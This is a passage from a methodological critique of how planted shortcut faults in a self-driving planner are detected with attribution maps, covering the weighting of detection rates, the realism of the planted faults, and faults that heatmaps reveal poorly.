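The detection rate applies to real faults only if they resemble the planted ones. The total of 12 in 24, or 50%, gives each of the four shortcuts equal weight. If 70% of real faults were as diffuse as a color cast and the other three kinds made up 10% each, the average detection rate would be 30%. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the makers should report the rate for each kind of shortcut instead of relying on the average.

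Planted faults are probably easier to find than real ones. People tend to plant large effects, and Liu and Yang acknowledge that theirs were large. Faults from earlier versions of the planner have the same problem, because somebody managed to find them. Cues that already occur together in the recordings, like the paired sounds in Bolaños and colleagues' study, are more realistic than a sticker drawn on a windshield.

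Assessors can also tune the procedure to the test. Liu and Yang wrote a script with the three kinds of fault in mind, and it found all 24 faults. The makers should have a separate team choose the faults, keep the kinds secret and replace them after each round.

### Faults that maps show poorly

Some faults leave little or no trace in an attribution map, and the makers should plant these as well. The most dangerous is probably an ignored pedestrian. If the planner drives on as though the road were empty, the map is bright on the road ahead and dark on the pedestrian, as it is on the trees. The makers' 12,000 braking maps don't include this frame, because the car didn't brake. To detect this fault, they would have to collect frames with a pedestrian in the car's path and edit the pedestrian out. If the planned path stays the same, the planner was ignoring the pedestrian. To plant such a fault,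 they could train a copy of the planner on recordings in which the car never brakes for people with umbrellas.

Diffuse cues such as blur, haze or a color cast spread relevance over the whole picture. Delzer and Bender explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that heatmaps are particularly hard to read when several such cues overlap, for example a background texture and a color cast.

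A planner can also depend on two features together, like the copy that brakes for a sticker only when the road is wet. The map divides the relevance between the sticker and the road, so it may look the same as the map of a planner that responds a little to each. To identify the combination, the makers need four versions of the frame: one with both features, two with one feature each, and one with neither. Each further feature doubles the number of versions.
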